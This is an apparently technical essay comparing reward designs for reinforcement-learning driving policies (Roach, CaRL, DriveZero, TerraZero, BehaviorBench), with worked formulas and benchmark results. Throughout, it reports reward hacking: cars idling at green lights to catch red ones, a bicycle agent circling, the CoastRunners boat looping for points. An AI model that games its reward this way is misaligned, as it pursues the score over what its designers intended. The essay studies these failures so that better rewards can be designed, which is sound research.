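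Waiting at a green light is therefore a local optimum that mainly traps cars early in training, which fits what Jaeger and colleagues saw. Their example car had completed about 2 million of its 10 million training steps, and many of the training runs later escaped. But a fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red light, though it might also have slowed because junctions are dangerous.

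The Think2Drive reward makes the same shortcut much less attractive. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, standing at a green light loses about 0.5 points per step, and driving at the target speed earns about 2.1, including 1.1 for distance. Over the same 40 seconds, the waiting car collects about 250 points and a perfect driver about 840. Both rewards guide every step, so density alone does not create the loophole, which depends on how much the car can earn without making progress.

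### When the rules behind the reward are wrong

When hand-written rules compute the reward, the car also learns the rules' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe two such mistakes in Roach. On multi-lane motorways, the car slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the obstacle detector had counted them as in its way during training. It also tended to collide after right turns because the detector covered only about 40 degrees and missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. Zhang and colleagues suggest improving the detector or replacing the rules with a "less artificial" reward based on the state of the simulation.

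Another of Roach's faults comes from its route planner, which chooses a lane for every part of the route and sets lane changes at fixed places, regardless of traffic. Straying 3.5 metres from the chosen lane ends the episode. If another vehicle is alongside when a lane change is due, the car has to stop, possibly in the middle of a motorway, and wait for a gap. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the car often fails to stop and collides with the other vehicle.

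Changing the reward did not fix this by itself. Jaeger and colleagues allowed their own car to choose its lane, but it still followed the planner's choice most of the time, because the planned route was drawn on the map it received as input. It stopped doing so when they drew the route only inside junctions. Lane changes then caused fewer collisions, but the car sometimes took the wrong turn.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind limit a car to the skill of the rule-based planner behind them, but Roach's results suggest that the limit is looser. Roach's obstacle detector came from the CARLA Autopilot, a rule-based driver, yet Roach drove better than the Autopilot in most respects. In a test in busy traffic, Roach had a Driving Score of 95 to the Autopilot's 87, and it ran 0.13 red lights per kilometre to the Autopilot's 0.89. A car can outdo its rules because it also learns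 from episodes that end in infractions, and because the rules prescribe a speed but not how to use the pedals to reach it. However, the test did not include CARLA's staged hazards, where the detector's blind spots might matter more.

In racing, it is easier to see how rewarding a particular way of driving can hurt performance. For *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a realistic rally game, using only the screen image and the car's speed as input. Their reward penalised distance from the centre of the track, so more training would only have made the car better at staying there. Racing drivers cut across the track on bends to take them faster, but this car, in a sentence that Knox and colleagues quote, "will always try to remain in the track center".

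### Getting paid to go in circles

The best-known loopholes come from outside road driving. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, earning points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat repeatedly caught fire and hit other boats, but the program scored on average about 20% more than human players.

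Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers they surveyed. They suggest that researchers probably notice such behaviour while tuning a reward and change the reward before publication. Published rewards may therefore make loopholes look rarer than they are. Subtler loopholes, such as slowing down for green lights, are also harder to spot.

The flaw in the bicycle's reward can still appear in a modern formula. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, reward speed and progress along the lane, penalise distance from the lane centre, and deduct 40 points for crashing or leaving the road. As printed, their progress term is zero when the car faces the wrong way, so a car that drove forward, turned round, drove back and turned round again would be rewarded twice for the same stretch of road. Nothing in their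 results suggests that a car did this, and turning round in traffic is risky. Making the term negative for driving the wrong way would remove the double reward.

### Shaping that cannot pay for loops

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add guidance at every step without changing which policy is best. The engineer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. It might measure closeness to the goal, for example. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

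F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The car gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls.

Suppose a roundabout has three points, A, B and C, with potentials of 2, 4 and 3. The table compares one lap under the bicycle's rule, which rewards only getting closer, with one lap under potential-based shaping.

| Move | Bicycle's rule | Shaping, γ = 1 | Shaping, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
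| A to B | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2.7 − 4 = −1.3 |
| C to A | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1.8 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 | 1.6 − 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.81 × 1.2 = −0.542 |

Without discounting, a lap earns zero points. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 0.542 points, the same as waiting at A for three steps. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 points, and the discounted total over three steps is −0.542. Circling is therefore never better than standing still.

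The same holds for any path. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policy is best, a property called policy invariance. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that extra rewards without this form change the best policy in some environments.

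Roach's speed term could serve as a potential. The car would then gain one point when it stopped at a red light and lose it when the light turned green and the car did not move, leaving a small net loss from discounting. If the potential were based on distance from the track centre, the rally car would lose points as it moved towards the inside of a bend and regain them as it returned to the centre, so it could take the faster line while losing almost no reward overall.

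The guarantee covers only the extra reward, so if a crash scores higher than staying parked under the original reward, it still does under the shaped one. It also requires the potential to be zero at the end of every episode. Otherwise, a car that crashes ten metres from the goal can keep the points it earned for getting close. Finally, the guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may never find. Straight-line distance to the goal is a valid potential, but it can lead the car into a dead end early in training and make learning slower than with no shaping.

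Most of the driving papers in the survey by Knox and colleagues came out more than a decade after this method, but few seem to have considered it. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight of the 13 papers with shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the outcome the researchers wanted, and none discussed policy invariance or any similar guarantee. Only Toromanoff and colleagues and Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that they were shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues described any harm from it. Just three of the eight reported the returns of their trained cars, which a reader needs in order to tell whether a car crashes because training went badly or because crashing yields a higher return.

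### Where detailed rewards have helped

Some goals have many parts. Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program that beat champion players of the video game in 2021, had to be fast and fair. Its reward had separate penalties for any collision, for hitting a car from behind and for unsporting contact. A single collision penalty would have punished a driver who rams an opponent and the opponent equally. These terms score outcomes that people care about in a race, so much of this elaborate reward was not shaping. Jaeger and colleagues count Sophy among the projects that found simple rewards too weak in traffic.

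Shaping can also help in small-scale training. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues with mini-batches of 256 steps, cars trained with the Roach reward averaged a Driving Score of 34, compared with 21 for the simpler CaRL reward, but the CaRL reward did better with larger mini-batches. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, lists sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges.

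In a more recent success for a shaped reward, *Optimal Reward Shaping* trained a car to reverse into a space between two parked vehicles. The reward scored the car's distance from the space, its angle and how much of the car was inside the parking lane. The angle counted only once the car was almost entirely in the lane, because penalising it earlier can leave a car spinning far from the space. An automatic search adjusted eleven reward settings and three learning settings over up to 500 training runs of 10 million steps each. The best combination scored 95.6 out of 100 for parking quality, compared with an average of 26.7 over the range of settings tested.

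Those numbers compare the best settings with typical ones, so they overstate what an engineer would gain by tuning a reasonable first attempt. They also don't show how well a reward for successful parking alone would have worked. The car had help besides the reward, since half of its training episodes started at the edge of the parking lane or inside the space. The results do show how easily a shaped reward goes wrong. With badly chosen weights, some cars stayed on the road to avoid collisions, and others entered the parking lane and then jittered back and forth without straightening up.

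The reward formula may explain the jittering. One term rewards the car for entering the lane and penalizes it for leaving, much as potential-based shaping would. Another rewards it for every step it spends in the lane. At the highest weight in the search, a car that stays in the lane for the full 500 steps can collect almost 100 discounted points from this second term. Parking successfully earns about the same under the printed formula, but it ends the episode, so the car stops collecting the per-step reward.

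## Rewards built on route progress

The parking reward gave points repeatedly for the same achievement, so a car could score as much by lingering in the lane as by parking. In CARLA, the CaRL reward gives points for each stretch of road only once, and for nothing else. A fault either reduces the points for that stretch or ends the drive.

### The formula

At each time step t, the reward is

r_t = RC_t × Πp_t − T

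RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. The symbol Π means that the soft penalties, p_t, are multiplied together. Each soft penalty equals 1 while the car obeys a rule and is lower while the car breaks that rule. T is a terminal penalty, which applies only when an infraction ends the drive.

Suppose the route is 1 km long, the speed limit is 30 km/h and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it.

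| Speed (km/h) | Distance in one step (m) | RC_t | Speeding factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 34 | 0.94 | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 38 | 1.06 | 0.106 | 0 | 0 |

At 34 km/h, the car covers 13% more ground than it would at the speed limit in the same time, but earns 43% less reward. It can't make up the difference by driving the same stretch again, because it earns reward for each stretch only once. Driving 100 metres at 34 km/h loses 5 of the 100 points available.

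### What ends a drive and what reduces the reward

An appendix by Jaeger and colleagues lists five soft penalties for CARLA:

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Being away from the lane centre, outside junctions | 1 at the centre, falling to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | 1 at the limit, falling to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
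| Uncomfortable driving | 1 − 0.5 × (number of comfort limits exceeded) / 6 |

The six comfort limits cover acceleration along and across the car's path, two measures of jerk, the car's turning rate, and how fast that rate changes.

Six hard penalties end the drive: hitting anything, leaving the drivable area, running a red light, passing a stop sign without stopping, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other four.

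The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the drive. At a steady 30 km/h the car earns 0.083 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 a long stretch of road ahead is worth about 8.3 points. A crash therefore loses about 9.3 points, of which the penalty T accounts for only one. Because T is so small, a car early in training on a 1 km route scores higher than a parked car if it covers more than 10 metres before crashing, or 40 metres if clumsy driving cuts its reward per metre to a quarter.

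Dividing penalties into hard and soft lets the car learn which rules it may break to keep another. If a van blocks the lane, the car earns nothing for the few metres it drives around it on the wrong side of the road, but it can then earn reward for the rest of the route, whereas hitting the van ends the drive.

An untrained agent that steers and accelerates almost at random spends some of its time in the right lane, so it can learn even if the reward is zero whenever it leaves that lane. But it exceeds comfort limits nearly all the time, so the comfort factor has to stay above zero. A car that exceeds all six limits keeps half its reward, or a quarter if it is also on course for a collision.

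With multiplication, a stationary car earns zero whatever the factors are, so braking violently to a halt would go unpenalized. Jaeger and colleagues prevent this by making the comfort and near-collision penalties last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At 30 km/h, one near miss then loses the car about 4.1 discounted points, almost half as much as a crash. Waiting for the penalty to expire doesn't help, because a reward 50 seconds away is discounted to less than 1% of its value. A side effect is that a crash just after a near miss loses only about 5.2 points instead of 9.3, because the car has less future reward to lose for most of those 50 seconds.

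### Three principles

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles behind the design. First, the total reward is finite, which rules out shortcuts such as waiting at a green light for the next red one. Second, the reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, except in the case of the lane-centre penalty. There is no rule for when to brake for a pedestrian, for example, so the car has to learn this from its failed drives. Third, the best policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's measure, because completing a route without infractions earns the maximum on both.

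This last principle covers only perfect driving, and no trained car drives perfectly. Suppose one car hits a vehicle halfway along the route but would go on to finish, while another stops for good halfway without hitting anything. With CARLA's factor of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, their Driving Scores are 60 and 50, ignoring any penalty for slowness. Under the CaRL reward, the first car's drive ends at the collision, so it earns 49 points, against 50 for the car that stopped. The reward and the benchmark therefore rank the two cars in opposite orders, and the reward's order is arguably better here.

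### The mini-batch experiment

The main evidence for the design comes from a test on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes. Each route is 1 to 2 km long and has 5 to 21 staged hazards, and other traffic reaches 80 km/h. Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the Roach reward, which adds up scores for speed, position and heading. They trained cars with each reward, using mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps. For each result, they report the average Driving Score over five training runs and the standard deviation across runs.

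| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The Roach reward was 13 points better with small mini-batches but failed almost completely with large ones. The CaRL reward improved by 17 points with large mini-batches and gave much more consistent results.

Jaeger and colleagues attribute the failure to a local optimum in which the car stands still, as it did on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane has a perfect position and heading and misses only the speed reward. The Roach formula shows why a car early in training might settle for this. Suppose it drives at 3 metres per second on a clear road, one metre off centre, pointing 0.2 radians (about 11°) off course and jerking the wheel. It earns 0.5 for speed and loses 0.5 for position, 0.2 for heading and 0.1 for steering, so it scores −0.3 for the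 step. Standing still scores 0. Under the CaRL reward, the same step earns a small positive amount, because soft penalties can't reduce a reward below zero.

Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that mini-batch size matters because each update follows an average over the steps in the mini-batch. With 256 steps the average is noisy, and some updates may push the policy in a direction that looks worse at first but leads out of the local optimum. With 1,024 steps there is less noise, so the policy would be more likely to stay in the local optimum.

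The Roach car may have been learning slowly rather than trapped, because larger mini-batches probably meant fewer updates. The mini-batches were enlarged by recording four times as many steps before each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, as seems likely, the number of updates fell from about 156,000 to 39,000. At the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, which is consistent with either explanation. A longer run with the Roach reward and large mini-batches would help to separate the two. Either way, the car trained with the CaRL reward learned more from the same number of steps and updates.

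### From 31 to 64

Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators run at once. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384. The run took a week on one server with eight graphics processors, and the average Driving Score rose from 31 to 64.

| Planner | Type | Driving Score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions, relative to CaRL |
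|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.5 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 1 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 1.2 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 6.7 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 7.1 |

All five receive exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. The Think2Drive result comes from a reconstruction with some guessed settings, so it is weak evidence of how well that system can drive.

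PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored nine points higher than CaRL. It has an unfair advantage because it reads the type and setup of each upcoming hazard from the simulator, and it has special rules for some of them. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. But CaRL completed less of its routes, partly because it missed motorway exits, and it scored only two points higher than a planner trained to copy PDM-Lite.

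After 500 million training steps, CaRL reached closed-loop scores of 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic on nuPlan's Val14 scenes. Diffusion Planner, the strongest purely imitation-trained planner in the comparison, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed again scored higher than CaRL, at 92.8 and 92.1, but took about seven times as long to compute each decision. A CaRL variant with a reward tuned to the nuPlan score did better than PDM-Closed.

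The nuPlan version of the reward differed slightly from the CARLA version. It included a survival bonus and let the car drive up to half a metre from the lane centre without penalty, which left room to pass parked cars. It had no penalty for running red lights, because nuPlan's score does not count red-light violations and the human drivers in its recordings often appear to commit them, partly due to labelling errors.

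### How much of the gain came from the reward

CaRL scored 42 points more than Roach on longest6 v2, but the two differ in many ways besides the reward. Jaeger and colleagues report most of the intermediate steps, so readers can see where the points came from.

| Version, each building on the last | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 22 |
| PPO settings borrowed from Atari game research | 33 |
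| Average action instead of the most likely one in tests | 34 |
| CaRL reward with mini-batches of 1,024 | 38 |
| Fewer passes over the data and changes to the network | 41 |
| Wider view, with the route drawn only in junctions | 31 |
| 30 times as much data and mini-batches of 16,384 | 64 |

Changing the settings alone added 11 points. Roach's original settings reuse each batch of recordings for 960 updates with a very low learning rate, whereas the Atari settings make 16 larger updates. With the better mini-batch size for each reward, the CaRL reward leads 38 to 34. This gap could be due to chance, since each reward had only five training runs and the standard deviations were 3 and 7.

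The wider view lowered the score by ten points at first, but Jaeger and colleagues found it important for scores above 50, because Roach's view reached only 30 metres ahead, too short to spot fast traffic in time. More data and larger mini-batches brought by far the biggest gain, 33 points. They never trained with the Roach reward for 300 million steps, so it is unclear how much it would have improved. If the Roach reward does fail with large mini-batches, training with it at that scale would need far more sequential updates and take much longer. The strongest case for the CaRL reward is therefore that it made the larger run practical, though the only evidence for this is the single failed combination in the mini-batch experiment.

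The results also provide little evidence about comfort, because CARLA's Driving Score doesn't measure it and Jaeger and colleagues set the comfort limits loosely so that the car could obey them. In CARLA the car can brake at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, before the penalty applies. Their nuPlan limit, which comes from human driving, is about 4. Even with the stricter limits, CaRL scored 89 out of 100 for comfort on nuPlan, its lowest result on any part of the score. One likely reason is that exceeding a single limit reduces later rewards by only about 8%.

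### Whether sparse rewards trap learners

The CaRL reward is less sparse (zero at nearly every step) than its short formula suggests, because it guides the car along the route at every step. On a route with ten junctions, a car that fails at the last one earns about ten times as much as one that fails at the first. The reward gives much less guidance on avoiding danger, because the car gets a warning only when a collision is about a second away.

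The mini-batch experiment still gives the objection some support. With 256 steps per mini-batch, the CaRL reward did worse than the Roach reward and its results varied more from run to run. A laboratory that can run only a few slow simulators might be better off with the more detailed Roach reward. The results cover only PPO.

### The same reward on a car that can already drive

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the CaRL formula to a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and text into a driving plan. They first trained the model to imitate expert driving on about 3.1 million examples. They then froze the parts that process images and language, and used PPO to learn corrections to the planned path and speed. Because the car can already drive after the imitation stage, it is much less likely to learn to stand still.

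On longest6 v2, the Driving Score rose from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share of routes driven successfully rose from none to a quarter. The score is lower than CaRL's 64, but this car had to work from a camera image. Results at different scales fit the earlier pattern:

| Training steps | Mini-batch | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 18.4 |
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
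| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

The smallest run left the car driving worse than before. Shi and colleagues present the table as evidence for larger mini-batches, but the amount of training also grew tenfold, so either could explain the difference. Their results show that the CaRL formula can improve a camera-based driver, but they tried no other reward, so it is unclear whether the formula does this better than a more detailed reward would.

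The improvement was uneven on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one hazard each. The fairest comparison is with SimLingo, which was trained by imitation and uses the same vision-language model, InternVL2-1B, as one of CLEAR's two versions. That version scored higher than SimLingo on overtaking (66% vs. 57%) and giving way (69% vs. 53%), but lower on traffic signs (68% vs. 83%) and slightly lower on comfort. The traffic-sign result is surprising, since running a red light or a stop sign ends the drive under this reward.

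### Higher scores without a progress reward

Two later systems beat CaRL on nuPlan, and neither rewards progress along a route. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy called DriveRL, which then serves as the teacher for a camera-based car. Its reward is

r_t = h_t + (1 − d_t) × (g_t + Πq_t / 110)

The penalty h_t is 1 for a collision and at least 2, depending on speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the drive and sets d_t to 1, which cancels the rest of that step's reward. The bonus g_t is 0.5, given once, when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six factors q_t, each between 0 and 1, score crossing lanes, distance from the lane centre, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving earns a total of one point from the last term.

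The multiplication and the hard endings resemble CaRL, but the factors multiply a constant instead of progress. A car parked neatly in its lane can therefore collect up to one point, two thirds of the maximum:

| Drive | Driving quality | Goal | Penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, reaches the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Parked, with no faults | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect until it crashes halfway, short of the goal | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

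Unlike the CaRL reward, this reward gives a car more for staying parked than for crashing halfway. By the break-even formula, driving earns more on average than staying parked only if fewer than 25% of drives end in such a crash. Standing still also earns most of the available reward, the same weakness that Jaeger and colleagues blame for Roach's failure. DriveRL learned to drive anyway. Its scenes come from recordings of real traffic, and in half of them the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a car that stops in the road may be hit from behind.

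DriveRL scored 95.2 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with reactive traffic, about four points more than the standard CaRL in each case. But it also trained on about 52 billion steps, roughly 100 times as many as CaRL, with 196,608 scenes running at once on 96 graphics processors. The Xiaomi team found that larger mini-batches helped, but gave no figures.

In a smaller set-up, the team also added a red-light term to the reward. This cut violations from 3.9% to 2.0%, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light, but all six nuPlan scores fell by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The version with the headline scores has no red-light term, so its reward discourages running a red light only when that leads to a crash or some other fault.

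Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, went further from the CaRL design. Their reward for vehicles is a weighted sum of twelve terms:

| Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|
| Getting somewhere | Reaching the goal, speed, a tiny bonus for every step |
| Safety | Collisions, leaving the drivable area |
| Traffic rules | Red lights, stop lines |
| Manner of driving | Comfort, heading, lane position, changes of speed, reversing |

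Seven of the weights vary at random from car to car during training, and the policy receives them as input. The software also has a term for progress towards the goal, but its weight was zero in the reported runs. The policy trained with this elaborate reward scored 94.2 on Val14 with reactive traffic, compared with 90.6 for the standard CaRL. The reward includes a red-light penalty of at least three points, so a policy can score highly on nuPlan without leaving that rule out of its reward.

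TerraZero's result counts against the idea that only short or multiplied rewards benefit from large-scale training. Its reward adds up many terms, as Roach's does, but the sizes of those terms may explain why its cars don't end up standing still the way cars trained on Roach's reward did. Reaching a goal is worth one point, while a car that stands in its lane for a whole drive of 256 steps gets only the bonus for each step, a total of 0.0064 points. Under the Roach reward, a car standing at a red light gets a full point at every step.

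These comparisons can't show which reward is best, because the systems differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues trained by self-play on randomly generated scenes with roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and they credit those scenes for their results on unusual hazards. Both newer systems give their largest single bonus for reaching a goal, which is a sparser signal than CaRL's progress reward. But their training drives last only 22 to 26 seconds, so a policy early in training has a fair chance of reaching a goal by accident.

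## Three reward terms against a full set in the same simulator

BehaviorBench includes a test that isolates the effect of the reward better than the comparisons between CaRL and its successors do. Distelzweig and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture in PufferDrive, one with a three-term reward and the other with a nine-term reward. Both trained by self-play for 100 billion agent steps, or about 300 years of driving.

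### The two sets of weights

The last column of the table lists how much each term of the complex reward can add or subtract in a typical nine-second drive.

| Term | Simple reward | Complex reward | Effect on one drive (complex reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Collision at v m/s | −(0.5 + 0.1v) | −(3 + 0.1v) | −4 at 10 m/s |
| Leaving the road | −0.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Comfort | 0 | −0.05 per step for each limit exceeded | −13.7 if the car exceeds all three limits throughout |
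| Lane alignment | 0 | 0.025 | −2.5 for driving the wrong way at 10 m/s throughout |
| Lane centring | 0 | 0.0038 | −0.03 for staying a metre off centre |
| Velocity | 0 | 0.0025 | +0.02 for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s |
| Reversing | 0 | 0.005 | −0.05 for reversing throughout |
| Time spent moving | 0 | 0.000025 | −0.0002 |

The lane alignment term has a second weight, set to 1, which increases the penalty the faster the vehicle drives in the wrong direction. The terms for speeding and for following too closely are off in both rewards.

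The comfort term is much larger than the other additions. It penalises the car for accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 metres per second squared, or for jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. The car loses a full point if it exceeds one limit for two seconds, as much as it earns by reaching its goal. Apart from the term for wrong-way driving, the others barely affect the return.

The simple reward deducts 1.5 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, and the complex one deducts 4. A third run with three terms and the larger penalties would separate the effect of the penalties from that of the extra terms, but Distelzweig and colleagues do not report one.

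### Assertive driving from three terms

BehaviorBench scores a drive as zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of lane alignment (50%), lane centring (30%) and comfort (20%). The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. Random1k is a random sample, and Interactive1k contains the scenes that score highest on a difficulty formula whose factors include crossing paths, near-collisions and nearby vehicles.

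The table compares the policy trained with the simple reward to PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that narrowly beat CaRL on nuPlan. IDM controls the other cars.

| Scenes | Planner | Score | Reached goal | At-fault collisions | Comfort | Lane alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive1k | Simple reward | 45.1 | 80% | 4.0% | 28 | 69 |
| Interactive1k | PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 25% | 1.7% | 91 | 96 |
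| Random1k | Simple reward | 58.1 | 92% | 1.4% | 26 | 79 |
| Random1k | PDM-Closed | 63.9 | 68% | 1.2% | 89 | 94 |

(The learned policy's scores are averages over three training runs. Its other figures appear to come from one run.)

In the interactive scenes, the learned policy reached its goal three times as often as PDM-Closed and caused more than twice as many collisions. It also reached its goal more often in the random scenes, but scored lower there because it drove roughly. Its lead in the interactive scenes is partly due to PDM-Closed being unable to change lanes. The difficulty formula halves the difficulty score of any scene whose goal requires neither a lane change nor a turn, so Interactive1k probably contains many scenes that PDM-Closed cannot finish.

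Discounting encourages assertive driving under the simple reward, even though no term rewards it directly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a policy trained with a similar three-term reward averaged 38 steps per drive, while one also trained to stay close to human driving averaged 64. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points, and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The faster policy mostly followed the same paths as the human drivers but got far ahead of them.

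The comfort score of 28 means that, on average, the car exceeded more than two of the three comfort limits at each step. The available actions explain part of this. PufferDrive's default accelerations are 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 4 metres per second squared, forwards or backwards. Moving from one value to the next within a tenth of a second produces a jerk of about 13, over the limit of 5. If BehaviorBench uses these defaults, the car exceeds the jerk limit whenever it changes its acceleration. But exceeding that limit alone at every step would only lower the comfort score to 67, so the car must also have accelerated, braked or cornered hard much of the time.

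### Safe only among copies of itself

Distelzweig and colleagues tested both policies on Interactive1k at intervals during training, with either copies of the policy or IDM controlling the other cars. Among copies, the policy trained with the simple reward almost never caused a collision. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily as training continued. The policy trained with the complex reward showed the same pattern, with a larger gap between the two settings.

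Further tests of the simple reward used other kinds of traffic, including SMART, a model trained to imitate the road users in Waymo's recordings.

| Other cars in Interactive1k | At-fault collisions, simple reward | At-fault collisions, PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the simple reward | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% |

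Unlike replayed cars, copies of the policy brake or swerve for the learned car, which may be why it learned to take gaps that are safe only if the other driver gives way.

It is less clear why the gap was larger under the complex reward, whose crash penalty is higher. Perhaps the comfort term discourages emergency braking. Braking at 4 metres per second squared for one second exceeds the acceleration limit for ten steps and the jerk limit at least twice, which loses 0.6 points. A crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points plus the 1 point for the goal. Hard braking therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 12 percentage points. It may rarely lower the chance that much among predictable copies, and the car may then brake too late for an IDM car that behaves differently. Collisions were also more frequent at high jerk weights in the motorway-merging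 experiment. Distelzweig and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why extra terms don't prepare a car for strangers

Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same time. Under convention A the car on the left goes first, and under convention B the car on the right does. The table shows the two cars' combined reward, assuming that any crash happens at 10 metres per second and that a car that gives way exceeds one comfort limit for two steps.

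| Left car follows | Right car follows | What happens | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Left car goes first | 2 | 1.9 |
| B | B | Right car goes first | 2 | 1.9 |
| A | B | Both go and crash | −3 | −8 |
| B | A | Both wait until time runs out | 0 | −0.2 |

The comfort term lowers the value of both conventions equally, so it doesn't push training toward the one other drivers use. A larger crash penalty makes mismatches that end in a crash more heavily penalized, but a policy that trains only with copies of itself stops encountering mismatches once it settles on a convention, so it no longer gets practice at handling them.

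A team at the University of Tartu found such a private convention in the policy described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, whose reward has eight terms. The team built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road required the car there to give way, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. The two cars never collided. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one scene.

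A reward term can favour the right convention if it describes it, for example by penalising a side-road car that fails to give way. But an engineer has to write such a term for every rule that matters, and some are hard to write. The Tartu team has not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line.

Changing the training partners has a clearer effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also trained cars among replayed human drivers. These cars caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of drives among replayed humans and 0.8% to 1.2% of drives among copies of themselves. Cars can therefore overfit to their training partners without self-play.

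More self-play adds little once the policy has settled. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a BehaviorBench-style policy for another billion steps, and its average score on Interactive1k rose only from 58.5 to 58.7. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports that its agents reached 99.8% of goals in 10,000 new scenes, but those scenes do not necessarily include new kinds of driver.

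Some developers therefore mix other drivers into the training traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that can make a chosen share of the cars replay their recorded movements. *DriveZero*, from Xiaomi, combined learning cars with IDM and replayed ones. Its best self-play policy averaged 93.1 across six closed-loop tests, about the same as the version with a single learning car. That result doesn't show how either version copes with unfamiliar drivers, because nuPlan also tests them among IDM and replayed cars.

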